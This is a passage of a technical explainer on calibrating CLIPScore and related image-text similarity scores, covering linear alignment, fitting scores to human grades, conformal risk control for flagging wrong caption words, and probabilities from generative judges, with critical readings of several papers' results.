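A standardised score can be a step towards a guaranteed error rate. If the scores of genuine matches follow a bell curve, rejecting everything below $z=-1.64$ discards 5 percent of them. Using the fifth percentile of the reference scores as the threshold avoids assuming a bell curve. Both thresholds control how many correct images are rejected, but not how many wrong ones are accepted, and both require known images for every class. With ten images and a standard deviation of 0.03, the class average has a standard error of about 0.009, which is 1.3 nats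 in the worked example.

### Linear alignment of the two spaces

Instead of shifting the vectors, a user can rotate one set onto the other. Paischer, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Alignment of Vision-language Models for Image Captioning*, look for the matrix $W$ that brings image vectors $f_i$ closest to the vectors $e_i$ of their captions. They allow only rotations and reflections, which preserve all cosines between images. The problem then has an exact solution, called orthogonal Procrustes:

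$$\sum_i e_i f_i^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W = UV^{\top}$$

Here $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of the matrix on the left. (The paper prints $VU^{\top}$, which is correct for the transposed matrix.) The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary processor. It needs matched pairs from the target domain but no grades. The aligned score is the cosine between the caption embedding and $Wf$, with negative values set to zero and no factor of 2.5.

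The aligned score has its own scale. Captions from one system, ClipCap, had an average CLIPScore of 0.746 on COCO and 0.697 on VizWiz, a noisier collection. These correspond to cosines of 0.298 and 0.279, while the aligned scores were 0.461 and 0.201. Alignment turned a cosine difference of 0.02 between the collections into a difference of 0.26, and without human grades we can't tell how much of that reflects worse captions. Alignment also doesn't make one threshold suitable for both collections.

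Paischer and colleagues report that aligned scores agree better with human judgements on average across three collections. Their comparison of captioning systems is less convincing, because their own system, ReCap, picks its final caption by the highest aligned score and so has an advantage on that metric. On VizWiz, ReCap scores higher than a rival, SmallCap, on the aligned score (0.266 to 0.216) but lower on CLIPScore (0.735 to 0.750). ReCap also scores higher on CIDEr, which compares captions with references, so the aligned score's ranking may still be partly right.

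A more flexible linear map can add discrimination. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP's embeddings and found that each modality on its own encodes which attribute belongs to which object. On one set of scenes, the classifiers were 96 percent accurate for images and 100 percent for texts. The researchers then trained a linear map for the text embeddings, with swapped captions as wrong examples, and report significant gains on several benchmarks. An increasing function of the cosine could not produce these gains, because it never changes which of two pairs scores higher.

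### Fitting scores to human grades

The most direct way to convert a score into an expected human grade is to collect graded pairs and fit an increasing function from score to grade. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested this on six encoders that compare sentences with other sentences, so its numbers don't apply to image-text scores, though the same procedure can be used for them.

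Tacheny fitted three kinds of function to 5,749 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, whose human ratings he rescaled to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid has two parameters, a slope and an offset. Beta calibration has three and can rise at different rates near the top and the bottom of the scale:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c\,+\,a\ln u\,-\,b\ln(1-u))}}, \qquad u = \frac{s+1}{2}$$

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, without assuming any other shape. It needs more data to place its steps than a method that assumes a specific curve, and it gives equal values to scores on the same step.

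Among sentence pairs with an uncalibrated cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. The table shows three of the encoders calibrated with the sigmoid. "Precision" is the share of pairs scoring at least 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8. SICK-R is a second dataset, with ratings of how related two sentences are.

| Encoder | ECE on new STS pairs, before and after | Precision at 0.8, before and after | ECE on SICK-R, before and after |
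|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.042, 0.039 | 73%, 80% | 0.041, 0.111 |
| bge-base | 0.220, 0.025 | 52%, 85% | 0.117, 0.096 |
| gte-base | 0.359, 0.021 | 29%, 83% | 0.262, 0.072 |

On new pairs from the same benchmark, the fitted functions worked very well, and the three kinds gave almost the same ECE. A single threshold then gave nearly the same precision with every encoder. On SICK-R, the calibrated values were too low for all six encoders, and for all-mpnet they were worse than the raw cosine. The encoders still agreed much better than before calibration. Tacheny suspects that the different rating instructions caused the low values, but the sentences and the mix of pairs also changed. The mix matters because the average grade at a given score depends on how many bad pairs the sample contains, just as the probability of a match depends on the prior.

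The shape of the calibration function matters mainly for the highest scores. A sigmoid stays below 1 even at a cosine of 1, and none of the test pairs reached a sigmoid-calibrated score of 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject them all. CLIP's cosines between 0 and 0.4 correspond to values of $u$ between 0.5 and 0.7, where both logarithms are nearly linear. Beta calibration would therefore have little advantage over a sigmoid unless the user first rescaled the scores to a wider range.

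Fitting such a function for an image-text encoder would take a few thousand graded captions from the intended domain. The function would remove the domain's overall shift, but it would still give two captions with the same score the same grade, even if a high caption offset had raised one of the scores.

### Conformal risk control and word-level error flags

*Conformal* methods use a labelled calibration set to choose thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the underlying model. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) applied them to CLIPScore in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, to flag wrong words in a caption and to attach an interval to the caption's score. They used two multilingual models trained on LAION data, with ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 image encoders.

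Both applications start by getting many scores for each image-caption pair instead of one. The method hides random image patches and random content words of the caption from the encoders, then computes the CLIPScore of every masked version of the image with every masked version of the caption.

The method judges a word by comparing scores with and without it. If hiding "cat" raises the score, "cat" probably doesn't fit the picture. The method averages this change over all versions of the text that hide the word, passes the average through a sigmoid, and flags the word if the result exceeds a threshold $\lambda$.

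The calibration set determines $\lambda$. For each possible threshold, Gomes and colleagues measure the error rate $\hat R(\lambda)$ on captions with known wrong words and add a safety margin for the size of the sample. They then take the lowest threshold for which this upper bound, there and at every higher threshold, stays within the tolerance $\alpha$. The guarantee is

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) < \alpha\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

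where $R$ is the true error rate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the calibration set was misleading. The simplest version of the margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ for $n$ examples. With $\delta=0.1$, it adds 3.5 percentage points for 955 examples and 0.5 for 39,530. Gomes and colleagues combine two tighter bounds.

Conformal guarantees normally assume *exchangeability*, which means that swapping calibration and test examples wouldn't change the statistics. The bounds used for the margin require a slightly stronger assumption, that the examples are independent draws from one population. Gomes and colleagues write that the guarantee holds under a shift that is "not too severe", but they don't define "too severe" in the proof. The argument also requires that the error rate never rises as the threshold rises. This is true of the share of correct words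 that the method flags, but not necessarily of the share of flagged words that are correct.

The table gives the results for ViT-B/32. FOIL-it contains COCO captions in which one object may have been replaced by a similar one. Rich-HF contains prompts for AI-generated pictures, and people have marked the words in each prompt that don't match its picture.

| Tolerance | FOIL-it: flagged words that were correct | FOIL-it: swapped words located | Rich-HF: correct words flagged |
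|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 33.7% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 40.2% | 16.9% |
| 30% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 48.8% | 48.6% |

On FOIL-it, the test error rates are above the tolerance at all nine levels that Gomes and colleagues tried, but by at most 0.27 points, which could be chance. On Rich-HF, which has only 955 calibration examples, the error rates differ more from the tolerance, in both directions. The Rich-HF calibration and test captions also differ in length, and Gomes and colleagues warn that thresholds set on long captions are too strict for short ones.

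When they applied the threshold set on FOIL-it for a 20 percent tolerance to FOIL-nocaps, which has a wider range of objects, 18.6 percent of the flagged words were actually correct, so the control held under a moderate shift. But limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that the method finds the errors. At the same tolerance on FOIL-it, it located 40 percent of the swapped words, or 51 percent with ViT-H/14, while the best gradient-based method in the comparison located 84 percent.

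On Rich-HF, the conformal method's F1 scores (41.7 and 42.7) appear to be slightly below those of the two fine-tuned models (43.3 and 43.9), although the paper claims to beat both. They are above the score of ALOHa, which uses a large language model (34.4). These comparisons assume that the paper's rows for the other methods list F1 before precision and recall, because the F1 scores as printed don't lie between precision and recall, as they must.

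### Intervals around a CLIPScore

Gomes and colleagues aim for wider intervals where CLIPScore is further from the human grade, and measure the correlation between the interval's width and that error. They don't try to make the intervals contain the human grade 90 percent of the time, as a user might expect of calibrated intervals, because CLIPScore isn't on the human scale.

The method fits a truncated bell curve to the masked scores of each pair and multiplies its standard deviation by a factor $\lambda$. This factor affects the correlation only because the curve is cut off at CLIPScore's limits, so rescaling changes its mean and spread differently for different pairs. Without the cutoff, multiplying every standard deviation by the same number wouldn't change the correlation. The method selects $\lambda$ through a series of significance tests on 2,310 graded pairs from VICR, a collection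 of rated captions. The table shows the correlation times 100.

| Human grades | ViT-B/32, before and after | ViT-H/14, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VICR | 22.1, 36.4 | 42.6, 49.6 |
| Polaris | 38.1, 44.1 | 60.2, 70.1 |
| Flickr8K-Expert | 2.8, 13.4 | 24.0, 23.1 |
| Composite | 18.3, 26.1 | 18.3, 27.1 |

The correlation improved in seven of eight cases, but tau with the human grades fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The formal guarantee for the intervals is doubtful because the bounds behind the significance tests apply to averages of separate errors, and a correlation isn't one.

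A more direct method would apply conformal prediction to a fitted map $g$ from score to grade. The user takes $n$ graded pairs that were not used to fit $g$, with scores $s_i$ and grades $y_i$, computes the errors $|y_i-g(s_i)|$, and sets $q$ to the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest. With 999 pairs and $\alpha=0.1$, that is the 900th. If a new pair with score $s$ is exchangeable with those 999, the interval $g(s)\pm q$ contains its grade with at least 90 percent probability. This guarantee is an average over all pairs, so coverage could still be 95 percent for photographs and 70 percent for screenshots.

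### Asking a generative model for a probability

A generative vision-language model processes image and text together and writes an answer. A metric can ask such a model whether a caption fits an image and use the probability of "yes":

$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

The model can check details that two separate embeddings may lose, but it has to process every pair from scratch.

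The result lies between 0 and 1, but that doesn't make it calibrated. It can change with the wording of the question and with how often "yes" was the right answer in training. It also has the same problem with the prior. Suppose that in a pool where half of all pairs fit, 80 percent of the pairs with $p=0.8$ fit. In a pool where one pair in a hundred fits, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 99, and only about 4 percent of the pairs with $p=0.8$ fit. The model scores one pair at a time, so a pair gets the same $p$ whichever pool it came from.

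Ratings also need calibration. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested model judges that rate captions from 0 to 9, while the experts for Flickr8K graded from 1 to 4. The judges' strong results are rank correlations, which don't measure calibration. As with a cosine, a user can take the log-odds of "yes", or the average digit, as the raw score, fit an increasing function on labelled pairs, and measure the expected calibration error (ECE) on other labelled pairs.
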